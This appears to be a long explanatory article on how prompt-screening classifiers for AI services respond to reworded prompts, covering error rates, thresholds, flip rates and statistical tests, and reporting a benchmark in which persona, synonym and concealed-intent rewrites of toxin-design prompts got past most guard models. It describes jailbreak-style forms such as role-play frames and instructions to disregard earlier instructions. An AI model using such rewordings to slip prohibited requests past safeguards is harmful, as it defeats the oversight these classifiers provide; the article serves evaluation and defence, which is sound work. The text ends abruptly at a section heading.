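# How well prompt-screening classifiers hold up when the wording of a prompt changes

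## What does a prompt-screening classifier do, and what errors can it make?

A prompt-screening classifier, or input classifier, is a program that checks the text a user sends to an AI service before the service answers. Companies that run chatbots and similar products on large language models use these classifiers to catch requests their rules prohibit, such as those for help with malware or weapons. The classifier gives each prompt a score, which the service compares with a fixed threshold to decide whether to flag it. This process can flag a prompt that the rules permit (a false positive, or false alarm) or let a prohibited one through (a false negative, or missed request).

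Wording affects both kinds of error. People can phrase the same request in many ways, and a classifier trained on a limited range of phrasings may flag one version and allow another.

### The path of one prompt

Suppose a school runs a homework helper on top of a general language model, with a single rule: the helper explains things, but it does not write essays for pupils to hand in. A pupil types "Write me a 500-word essay on the causes of the French Revolution." The text goes to the input classifier first, which returns a number between 0 and 1, say 0.93. The school has set its threshold at 0.5, so the system flags the prompt. Another pupil asks "What caused the French Revolution?", the classifier returns 0.04, and the main model answers. (A score of 0.93 need not mean a 93% chance that the prompt breaks the rule. How closely scores match actual frequencies is a separate property, calibration.)

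The service decides what happens to a flagged prompt. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report on a family of openly released input classifiers, lists the usual options: allow the prompt anyway, block it, pass it to a larger model, ask the user to clarify, log it, or send it to a human reviewer. The operator of a consumer chatbot and a firm in a regulated sector may also apply different thresholds to the same scores. Customers of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, can arrange for Claude Opus 4.8 to answer requests that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 have blocked, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*.

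Some systems use two thresholds. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Google DeepMind. A prompt that scores at or below the lower threshold passes, one that scores at or above the upper threshold is flagged, and anything in between goes to a larger, slower language model that takes more compute to run. When the larger model read 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars are wide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a different two-stage system at Anthropic, in which a flag from a first stage that takes little compute calls in a stronger classifier. Because the first stage can't refuse anything itself, it can flag prompts more readily, and in one version it sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger classifier.

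When a user gets no answer, the input classifier may not be the cause. The main model is also trained to decline some requests, and Anthropic's programming interface returns the status "refusal" in both cases. Bricken and colleagues point to a separate category field that identifies the classifier responsible. Screening and refusal can disagree even when one model does both. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) asked language models whether prompts were harmful and separately gave them the same prompts as ordinary requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the prompts it had classed as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

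Output classifiers check the model's answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that responds to a safe question, how to buy a tiger in America, with unsafe advice to steal one from a zoo. Cunningham and colleagues use exchange classifiers, which judge an answer together with its prompt, because some answers look innocent on their own. If an input classifier misses a harmful request, the main model may still decline it or an output classifier may stop the reply. A false alarm can be corrected only if the service has built in an escalation or a fallback.

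### Kinds of classifier

The simplest screen is a keyword list, which flags any prompt that contains a listed word. The homework helper could list "essay". This takes very little computing power and anyone can inspect the list, but it flags "How should I begin an essay?", which the school permits, and misses a pupil who asks for "five hundred words I can hand in". Here "essay" is a trigger word, a word common in prohibited prompts that raises the score even in permitted ones. More complex classifiers can learn trigger words from their training data.

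Small fine-tuned encoders learn from examples that people have labelled permitted or prohibited. An encoder is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers; the best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers take an encoder that has already learned from a large body of text, add a small output layer, and continue the training on the labelled examples. OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier is similar, but it is built on a decoder, the type of network that generates text. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the developers started from a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight outputs, each scoring one category of content, such as violence or self-harm. Models of this size are fast and cheap to run, but their categories are fixed in training, so a new policy requires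 new labels and more training.

A guard model is a language model that developers have fine-tuned or prompted to act as a classifier. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for later ones. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on data from a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. The model's input contains the policy, as numbered categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation to classify. Its output begins with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and the score is the model's probability for that first word. Because the policy is part of the input, a service can change a category by editing text, and the same model can classify either prompts or responses, depending on the instruction. Guard models have since become much smaller. For example, the two versions of *HaloGuard 1.0* have 0.8 and 4 billion parameters.

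A general language model can also screen prompts without fine-tuning. Mariaccia and colleagues simply instructed GPT-4 to sort prompts into harmful and benign. It caught about 87% of harmful prompts, whether plainly worded or disguised, and flagged 1.5% of benign ones. LLM Guard, an open-source screening tool in the same comparison, caught none of the plainly worded harmful prompts in nine of the eleven categories of harm. GPT-4 had also done the first round of labelling for the benchmark, which may have inflated its results somewhat, although the researchers kept a separate set of prompts for testing it. The models and tools in the comparison are now old. The main drawback of this approach is cost. Kramár and colleagues note that a second model as capable as the first could double the expense of every request. Their prompted classifier also returns only a verdict, with no score, so there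 is no threshold to adjust.

Probes avoid most of that cost. While the main model processes a prompt, it produces internal activations, long lists of numbers at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest version it multiplies the activations $x_j$ at token $j$ by a learned list of weights $w$, averages over the $n$ tokens, adds a constant $b$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the function $\sigma$:

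$$\text{score} = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right)$$

The probe adds very little computation because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes use less than one ten-thousandth of the computation of a prompted language model, with comparable accuracy on requests about cyberattacks. However, a probe trained on one model's activations does not work on another's.

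### Two error rates and one threshold

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of permitted prompts that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of prohibited prompts that it lets through, so the two rates have different denominators.

Eight example prompts to the homework helper show how the threshold links the two kinds of error. The four permitted prompts score 0.05, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.60, and the four prohibited prompts score 0.30, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95.

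| Threshold | Permitted prompts flagged | Prohibited prompts let through | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0% | 50% |

No threshold gets all eight right, because the two groups of scores overlap. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the school needs a classifier that separates the groups better.

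Where to put the threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and developers have made opposite choices. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of error rates in which false alarms on ordinary traffic count ten times as much as missed attacks, reasoning that real attacks are very rare. For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer harmful requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign.

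Changing a classifier's policy, like changing its threshold, can change which prompts it blocks. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the classifier's list of permitted and prohibited content in detail and retrained it. A student whose question about cell division was blocked by the first version would consider that a false alarm, but the block was arguably correct under a policy that covered nearly all of biology. Error rates therefore mean little unless the reader knows which policy was used to label the prompts.

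Error rates also depend heavily on which permitted prompts a tester chooses. Kramár and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier, on several sets of prompts. It flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts but 14.09% of "hard negatives", legitimate cybersecurity questions that superficially resemble attacks. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instructions, flagged 6.71% of the hard negatives but missed 16.01% of the attacks, so here too one error rate fell while the other rose.

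Even a very low FPR can produce mostly false alarms when prohibited prompts are rare. Take 1,000,000 prompts of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful, and a classifier with an FNR of 5%. It catches 950 and misses 50. If its FPR is 0.5%, it also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 permitted prompts, and only 16% of its alarms are right. Cut the FPR to 0.05% and the false alarms drop to about 500, which brings the share of correct alarms to about 66%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula for this share, the precision. With $p$ for the base rate, meaning the proportion of all prompts that are prohibited, it reads:

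$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,(1-\text{FNR})}{p\,(1-\text{FNR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FPR}}$$

When $p$ is small and the base rate falls tenfold, the FPR must also fall roughly tenfold to keep precision the same. A table in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers defences against deceptive calls, shows this for a detector that catches 90% of attacks. The detector's precision is 47.6% when the base rate and FPR are both 1%, and 47.4% when both are 0.1%.

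Base rates for real traffic are hard to find. Markov and colleagues reported that 0.04% of sampled user prompts at OpenAI involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful content with threats, while about 3.4% of a random sample fell under at least one of their categories. These figures date from 2022 and the traffic has surely changed, but they show how much the answer can vary. The table applies the formula to these rates, again with 1,000,000 prompts and an FNR of 5%.

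| Base rate | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 0.017% (hateful threats) | 0.05% | 162 | 500 | 24% |
| 3.4% (any category) | 0.5% | 32,300 | 4,830 | 87% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* therefore recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates. It also warns against using an FPR from deliberately difficult test cases, which may be much higher than the rate on everyday traffic (for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14.09% compared with 0.3%). The same arithmetic partly explains the appeal of cascades. If a first stage passes on a tenth of the traffic and nearly all of the harmful prompts, the base rate at the second stage is almost ten times as high. The gain in precision is smaller than that increase suggests, because the permitted prompts that remain are harder to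 distinguish from harmful ones.

### Four ways to change a prompt

A perturbation is a change to a prompt's wording, length or format, made to test how the classifier responds. Before calling a changed verdict an error, the tester has to know whether the verdict should have changed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction for text classifiers in general in *Beyond Accuracy*, which introduced a test method called CheckList. In an invariance test, the tester applies a label-preserving perturbation, meaning one that doesn't change the correct verdict, so the output should stay the same. For example, swapping one city for another in a tweet about an airline should not change the sentiment score. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should move the output in a particular direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to the tweet should not make the score more positive.

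Rephrasing a prompt normally preserves its label, as long as the request stays the same. "I need five hundred words on why the French Revolution happened, ready to hand in" is the same request as the original prompt, so a correct classifier flags both. "Help me plan an essay on the French Revolution" uses similar words but is a different request, which the school allows.

Adding irrelevant text around a request should not change the verdict either. If the pupil pastes in three paragraphs about sports day and then asks for the essay, the classifier should still flag the prompt, and it should not flag a permitted question because the same paragraphs surround it. But a sentence explaining that the writer is a teacher who wants a sample essay for a marking exercise is relevant, because it gives the purpose of the request, and under many policies it could properly change the verdict.

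Jailbreak-style syntax covers the forms typical of attempts to get round a model's rules, such as role-play frames, instructions to disregard earlier instructions, and encodings that turn the text into other characters. "You are a pirate captain. Write, in your pirate voice, a 500-word essay on the causes of the French Revolution for me to hand in" is still a request for an essay, while "You are a pirate captain. Tell me what caused the French Revolution" is a permitted question. A classifier that flags the second prompt has reacted to the role-play rather than the request. Mariaccia and colleagues built their benchmark with harmfulness and adversarial form as separate axes. However, a service may prohibit any attempt to override its rules, whatever the underlying request, in which case the form itself is a reason to flag the prompt. An elaborate disguise can also change a prompt so much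 that it no longer makes the original request. For this reason, when Kramár and colleagues had a language model recast attack prompts as stories, they used an automatic check that the replies were harmful.

Unlike the other rewordings, reducing a prompt to keywords may change the right verdict. "French Revolution causes essay" could come from a pupil who wants an essay written or from one looking for something to read. The keywords omit the verb, which was the only part of the prompt that broke the rule. The prompt may now be permitted, or there may be no single right verdict without a policy on ambiguous prompts. A classifier that lets the keywords through has therefore not necessarily made an error, and one that flags them with the same confidence as the full sentence was probably relying on the topic.

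The type of error that a label-preserving change can cause depends on the original prompt. If the verdict on a prohibited prompt switches to "allow", the classifier has missed a request, and if a permitted prompt becomes flagged, it has raised a false alarm. The flip rate, which is the share of prompts whose verdict changes in either direction, combines the two.

### Early tests and early classifiers

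The first broad evidence that ordinary text classifiers fail such tests came from outside AI safety. Ribeiro and colleagues applied CheckList to commercial sentiment classifiers, which label texts as positive, negative or neutral. Adding a random web address or user name to a tweet doesn't affect its sentiment, but it changed the output in 9.6% of cases for Microsoft's product, 13.4% for Google's and 24.8% for Amazon's.

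*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020; published 2021) brought the approach to content moderation. It has 3,728 short test cases in 29 groups, 18 with hateful content and 11 with harmless texts that share its vocabulary or grammar, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, recognised 98.6% of explicit statements of hatred. On sentences that negate a hateful statement, and so are not hateful, it was right only 3.8% of the time, and two fine-tuned BERT models were right between 12% and 13% of the time. SiftNinja, another commercial product, had the best score of the four on the negated sentences, 96.2%, because it flagged hardly anything. It caught only 7.9% of the explicit hatred.

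Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found similar patterns in their own classifier. It gave "I hate black cats!" a high score for hate. It also gave high hate scores to texts containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The researchers then deleted words from training examples one at a time for as long as the score stayed above 0.8, which shortened the average text from 722 characters to 16. About 97% of the remaining fragments were still unsafe, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had mostly learned the right features. The result also shows how little of a prompt such a classifier may need to give a confident score, and how little the rest may affect that score.

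Llama Guard followed in December 2023. Inan and colleagues argued that existing moderation tools suited chatbots poorly because they did not distinguish a user's question from a model's answer, enforced one fixed policy, could not be fine-tuned by customers, and used small networks. Llama Guard addressed all four complaints by using a larger language model with the policy in its input. It did not end the problem of reliance on trigger words, which *HaloGuard 1.0* still treats as a central failure of guard models in July 2026. Its developers built their training data around pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

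## How do you test whether rewording changes its verdict?

An ordinary test set can't separate a classifier that recognises harmful requests from one that recognises trigger words, because many of the harmful prompts in it contain both. To tell them apart, a tester changes the wording, keeps the request the same, and compares the verdicts:

1. Collect harmful and harmless prompts and label each one under a written policy.
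2. Fix the threshold, using other data.
3. Run the classifier on the originals.
4. Apply the same perturbation to every prompt in both groups.
5. Check that each variant still deserves its original's label.
6. Run the classifier on the variants and compare each one with its own original.

### Choosing the prompts and the threshold

A test on harmful prompts alone can't detect false alarms, and it can make a worse classifier look better. Suppose that rewriting the eight homework prompts from the previous section in the voice of a pirate captain adds 0.25 to every score, up to the maximum of 1, and the threshold stays at 0.5. The classifier now catches all four prohibited prompts, including the one it used to miss, whose score rises from 0.30 to 0.55. A tester who tried only the prohibited prompts would report that role-play improves the classifier. But the permitted prompt that scored 0.45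 now scores 0.70, so the FPR rises from 25% to 50%.

Scores can also shift the other way. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025), adding encyclopedia passages to prompts changed some verdicts. Among the changed verdicts, 72% of those on harmful prompts went from right to wrong, compared with 33% of those on harmless prompts. The passages seem to have pushed the classifiers towards "safe" in both groups, and testing harmful prompts alone could not have shown this.

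The harmful group should include prompts that the classifier already misses, because dropping them biases the test. Almost any rewording raises some scores and lowers others. If every prompt starts above the threshold, only the decreases can change a verdict, so a rewording with no overall effect will seem to make the classifier catch fewer harmful prompts.

Choosing the threshold after seeing the variants' scores introduces a different bias, because the tester can pick whichever value gives the fewest changed verdicts. A threshold so high that no prompt reaches it will always give none. Verdicts are a coarse measure even when the threshold is fixed in advance. At a threshold of 0.5, a fall in score from 0.52 to 0.48 changes the verdict, but a much larger fall from 0.95 to 0.55 does not, so keeping the scores as well is useful.

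Some guard models choose their output words partly at random, so they may give different verdicts on the same text. She et al. turned this randomness off. Where that isn't possible, the tester can run every original prompt twice and use the disagreements as a baseline.

### Checking that the label has survived

Writing hundreds of variants by hand is slow, so testers often ask a language model to write them, and sometimes the same model also checks them for matching meaning. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, for both jobs, though they paraphrased chatbots' answers rather than users' prompts. They tested the model as a checker on 1,379 pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar or better. Accepting only its most confident answers raised that figure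 to 92%, but the model then found just 6.5% of the truly similar pairs.

The 64% figure probably understates the checker's precision in real use. Precision rises with the share of good pairs a checker is given, and only about a quarter of the test pairs were truly similar, while most paraphrases written by a model presumably are. Some bad pairs will still get through. One example pair in Pinneri and Louizos rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard 3 gave the first sentence a safety score of 0.21 and the second 0.90. The second sentence allows in anyone with permission, so the two don't mean quite the same thing, and the gap in scores may be a less serious inconsistency than it looks.

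Using the same model to reword prompts and to check the rewordings makes changes in meaning harder to find. A model that drops a qualification because it judges the detail unimportant may well approve the result for the same reason. A model trained to avoid harmful content may also soften a prohibited request when rewording it, in which case the classifier makes no error by allowing the softened version.

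This is why people need to check at least a sample of the variants. They should judge each one under the policy without knowing the classifier's verdict, since someone who knows the verdict changed may look harder for a way to justify the change. The sample should also be random, because people who check only the variants whose verdicts changed will catch changes wrongly counted as failures but miss variants whose verdicts should have changed and didn't.

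A random sample also lets the tester correct the checking model's count. Suppose the model flags 5% of 400 variants as changed in meaning. People check a random 50 of the 400 and find five that changed, while the model flagged two of the same 50. The human rate is 10% and the model's is 4%, so the tester adds the difference of six percentage points to the model's overall rate of 5% and gets 11%.

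This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to correct a large set of machine judgements. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends it whenever a language model supplies the data for a statistical test. In his simulations, tests on uncorrected judgements produced too many spurious findings even when the model agreed closely with people. For several measures of agreement on rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". With yes-or-no judgements, closer agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it. His software reports corrected results only when there are at least 15 human labels.

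### Counting the flips

Once the variants have passed the check, the tester compares verdicts and works out the flip rate. If $g(x_i)$ is the classifier's verdict on prompt $i$ and $g(x_i')$ its verdict on the variant, then over $N$ prompts

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[g(x_i)\neq g(x_i')\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't contain the correct label. This makes the flip rate cheap to compute, because the tester only has to know that the right verdict has stayed the same, not what it is. It also means, as She and colleagues point out, that the flip rate is not a measure of accuracy.

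If the prompts are labeled, the tester can split the flips by direction. A negative flip changes a correct verdict to a wrong one, and a positive flip does the reverse. The terms come from work on software updates. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses them to compare an old and a new model on the same inputs, whereas a rewording test compares original and reworded prompts on the same model.

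The negative flip *rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of prompts, while the negative flip *ratio* is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of flips. If a classifier flips on only one of a thousand prompts and that flip is negative, its negative flip rate is 0.1% but its negative flip ratio is 100%.

*Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) notes that the negative flip rate can never exceed the error rate after the change, since every negative flip is one of those errors. This makes the negative flip rate hard to compare between models with very different error rates. The paper therefore divides it by the error rate after the change, which gives the share of those errors that the change introduced.

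When each original has several paraphrases, some researchers use the label flip rate instead. Pinneri and Louizos define it as the share of originals for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. This figure tends to grow with the number of paraphrases, even if the classifier and the quality of the paraphrases stay the same. If each of $k$ paraphrases flips independently with probability $q$, then

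$$\text{label flip rate} = 1-(1-q)^k$$

| Paraphrases per original | Label flip rate if each flips with probability 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 15 | 54% |
| 30 | 79% |

Flips under real paraphrases are not independent, because a prompt that scores close to the threshold is likely to flip under many of them. With fifteen paraphrases and an average flip rate of 5%, independent flips would give a label flip rate of 54%. If instead the same 5% of originals flipped under every paraphrase and the rest never flipped, the label flip rate would be 5% however many paraphrases the tester wrote. The actual rate could be anywhere in between, or above 54% if the flips were spread as evenly as possible over the originals. A label flip rate is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the number of paraphrases and the average flip rate per paraphrase.

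Which figure matters more depends on who rewords the prompt. An ordinary user phrases a question once, so the average flip rate describes that user's risk of an inconsistent verdict. Someone trying to get a prohibited request through can keep rephrasing until one version works, so the label flip rate, restricted to harmful prompts the classifier caught at first, is more relevant.

### A worked test

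In a hypothetical example, a tester paraphrases 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts once each. The classifier catches 180 of the harmful originals but only 150 of their paraphrases.

| Harmful prompts | Paraphrase caught | Paraphrase missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original caught | 144 | 36 | 180 |
| Original missed | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

The FNR rises from 10% to 25%. Of the 42 flips, 36 are negative and 6 are positive, so the flip rate is 21% and the negative flip ratio is 86%. Of the 50 requests the classifier now misses, 36 (72%) are new misses.

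Among the harmless prompts, the classifier flags 10 originals and 14 paraphrases.

| Harmless prompts | Paraphrase flagged | Paraphrase passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original flagged | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Original passed | 8 | 182 | 190 |
| Total | 14 | 186 | 200 |

The FPR rises from 5% to 7%. The classifier raised 8 new false alarms and cleared 4 old ones, so the flip rate is 6% and two thirds of the flips are negative.

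Both error rates rose, but another sample of prompts would have given somewhat different numbers, so the tester needs to check whether either rise is larger than chance would produce.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, is designed for before-and-after data of this kind. It ignores the prompts whose verdict stayed the same. If paraphrasing has no overall effect on the error rate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The 42 flips among the harmful prompts should then divide roughly 21 to 21. With $n_-$ for the number of negative flips and $n_+$ for the number of positive flips, the test statistic is

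$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_--n_+)^2}{n_-+n_+}$$

By convention, a value above 3.84 counts as statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a larger value only about 5% of the time. The statistic is $(36-6)^2/42$, or about 21.4, for the harmful prompts and $(8-4)^2/12$, or about 1.3, for the harmless ones. The test therefore establishes that paraphrasing makes this classifier miss more harmful requests, but not that paraphrasing changes the number of false alarms.

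The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when there are few flips, and common advice is to switch to another version below 20 or 25. With only 12 flips among the harmless prompts, the tester can calculate the coin-toss probabilities directly. The exact version of the test does this but tends to be too cautious, which means that it misses real changes. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the main versions and found that a compromise called the mid-p test performs well. If $X$ is the number of heads in $n_-+n_+$ fair tosses and $m$ is the smaller of the two counts, the mid-p value is

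$$p = 2\,P(X\le m)-P(X=m)$$

For a split of 8 to 4, the mid-p test gives a p-value of 0.27 and the exact test gives 0.39, both far above the usual limit of 0.05. A split of 10 to 2 would have fallen below the limit, with a mid-p value of about 0.02. Arawjo also recommends the mid-p version for a single comparison of yes-or-no results on small test sets.

A non-significant result does not show that the FPR stayed the same. If the tester had used 600 harmless prompts and found the same proportions, with 24 new false alarms and 12 old ones cleared, the statistic would be 4.0 and the rise would be significant. A real rise of two percentage points would matter because it would add 20,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts.

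It is therefore better to report a range for the size of each change along with the test. Arawjo favours a method by Bonett and Price, which adds 1 to each of the two flip counts and 2 to the number of prompts before applying the standard formula. This gives a rise in FNR of between about 9 and 21 percentage points, and a change in FPR of between a 1.6-point fall and a 5.6-point rise. If the tester had used different prompts for the two rounds, the range for the FNR would have been about 20% wider, because differences in difficulty between the two groups would have added noise.

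Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend a Bayesian method for the same purpose. In Arawjo's simulations of small test sets, Bonett and Price's method was more reliable than the Bayesian one in the worst cases and much faster to run.

McNemar's test compares the number of flips in each direction, so it can miss inconsistency when the two numbers are similar. If 20 harmful prompts had flipped each way, the statistic would be zero and the FNR unchanged, even though the classifier would have given inconsistent verdicts on a fifth of the prompts. The test also assumes independent pairs. Five paraphrases of each of 200 originals are not 1,000 independent pairs, because paraphrases of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Treating them as independent will make chance differences look significant. The easiest remedy is to pick one paraphrase per original at random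 for the test and use the others only for the flip rates.

A statistical test can't correct faulty labels either. Suppose a human check finds that in 20 of the 36 newly missed requests, the paraphrase softened the request enough that the policy now permits it. Removing those 20 pairs leaves 180 harmful prompts, with an FNR of 11% before paraphrasing and 17% after. The statistic drops from 21.4 to 4.5, which is still significant, but the estimated rise in FNR shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 6.

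### Intervals for small samples

Each error rate also needs its own confidence interval, especially when the tester breaks the results down by category and has only twenty or thirty prompts in each. The usual 95% interval is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ is the number of prompts. It relies on an approximation that fails in small samples, particularly for rates near 0 or 1. If a classifier misses none of 20 harmful prompts, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though 20 prompts are too few to show that the classifier never misses any.

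The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Result | Observed rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 missed | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 2 of 20 missed | 10% | −3% to 23% | 3% to 30% |
| 20 of 200 missed | 10% | 5.8% to 14.2% | 6.6% to 14.9% |
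| 50 of 200 missed | 25% | 19.0% to 31.0% | 19.5% to 31.4% |

At 200 prompts the two methods nearly agree. In smaller samples the usual interval is too narrow or includes impossible values. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tens of thousands of small test sets with known success rates. Even with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the data many times, also contained it too rarely. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval did well. Arawjo likewise recommends the Wilson interval for a single rate and advises against the bootstrap below 100 items.

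The same formula helps to decide how many variants people should check. If they read 50 at random and find no change of label, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is still 7%, which would be 14 of the 200 harmful paraphrases in the worked test. If they read 100 and find no change, the upper limit is just under 4%.

McNemar's test or an interval on the difference is the right way to check whether a rate has changed. Overlap between two Wilson intervals doesn't show that nothing changed, because each interval describes one rate on its own and doesn't account for the pairing.

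### What F1, accuracy and consistency can hide

Many papers on guard models report a single score, often accuracy or F1. Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the classifier gets right. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of harmful prompts that the classifier catches. With $TP$ for the number of harmful prompts caught, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for missed requests, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

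False alarms and missed requests enter this formula in the same way, so a rise in one can cancel a fall in the other. Suppose the tester takes the same 400 originals and this time puts each of them in a role-play frame, which makes the classifier more suspicious:

| | FNR | FPR | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 10% (20 of 200) | 5% (10 of 200) | 92.5% | 92.3% |
| With role-play frame | 4% (8 of 200) | 11% (22 of 200) | 92.5% | 92.8% |

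With role-play added, the classifier blocks more than twice as many harmless prompts. Its accuracy is unchanged and its F1 is slightly higher, so someone who saw only the accuracy and F1 columns would conclude that role-play has no effect on it.

F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. If the tester had used 2,000 harmless originals instead of 200, an FPR of 5% would have meant 100 false alarms, and F1 would have dropped from 92.3% to 75% even though neither error rate had changed. F1 scores are therefore not comparable between test sets with different proportions of harmful prompts.

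Consistency is no substitute for the error rates either. A classifier that calls everything safe has a flip rate and a label flip rate of zero, but it misses every harmful request. Pinneri and Louizos saw a milder version of this when they trained guard models to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, verdicts often became very stable, but mainly because the scores had drifted towards "safe", which they call being robust "in a trivial sense". Accuracy on a separate benchmark also fell by about 1%.

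The label flip rate for a subset of prompts can fall even when the classifier's verdicts don't change. Pinneri and Louizos also tried temperature scaling, which pulls overconfident scores towards 0.5 but never moves one across it, so every verdict at that threshold stays the same. Among texts with middling scores, the label flip rate of ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, still dropped from about 50% to 3%. Because no verdict had changed, the drop must have come from many stable texts with formerly extreme scores moving into the middle group.

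## What happens when a request is rephrased?

Rephrasing can make a guard model miss almost every request of a kind it previously caught at least half the time. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence. It introduces SPIKE-Bench, a set of 631 prompts that each ask a language model to design a toxic protein, and tests five input classifiers on the original and reworded prompts.

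Three of the five were general guard models: ShieldGemma-9B, Qwen3Guard-8B (from Alibaba) and Llama Guard 3. The other two were small encoders that the researchers fine-tuned on 300 toxin-design prompts and 300 harmless protein-design prompts, none of them from SPIKE-Bench. One started from BERT-base. The other, BioSafe-Guard, started from BioLinkBERT-large, which was pretrained on a large collection of biomedical papers.

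### Four rewrites of fifty prompts

The researchers picked 50 prompts at random and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite each one in four ways. The persona version presents the request as a student's question. The synonym version replaces specialist terms with near-synonyms and keeps the sentence structure. The concealed-intent version presents the request as legitimate medical research, and the keyword-removal version replaces the specialist terms with general descriptions. The table shows the percentage of prompts each classifier flagged, so the FNR is 100% minus that figure.

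| Classifier | Originals (full set) | Persona | Synonyms | Concealed intent | Keywords removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 50.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 52.0% | 2% | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 84.5% | 12% | 52% | 0% | 8% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 97.8% | 98% | 96% | 82% | 54% |
| BioSafe-Guard | 98.9% | 96% | 96% | 92% | 80% |

Trigger words explain only part of the guard models' losses. Llama Guard 3 caught 52% of the synonym versions but only 12% of the student persona versions. If it had depended on specialist vocabulary alone, the synonyms should have lowered its detection rate more than the persona did, since the paper's sample persona rewrite keeps much of that vocabulary. The academic setting seems to have made the model less likely to flag the requests.

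The wording of the policy also affects what guard models catch. ShieldGemma's 50.9% comes from a generic policy on dangerous content. In another experiment, Quan and colleagues gave ShieldGemma a policy written for this domain and placed it in front of Llama 3.1 8B, which refuses almost none of these prompts on its own. Together, the two models blocked 24.7% of the prompts, so the more specific policy apparently made ShieldGemma catch about half as many.

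### What fifty prompts can establish

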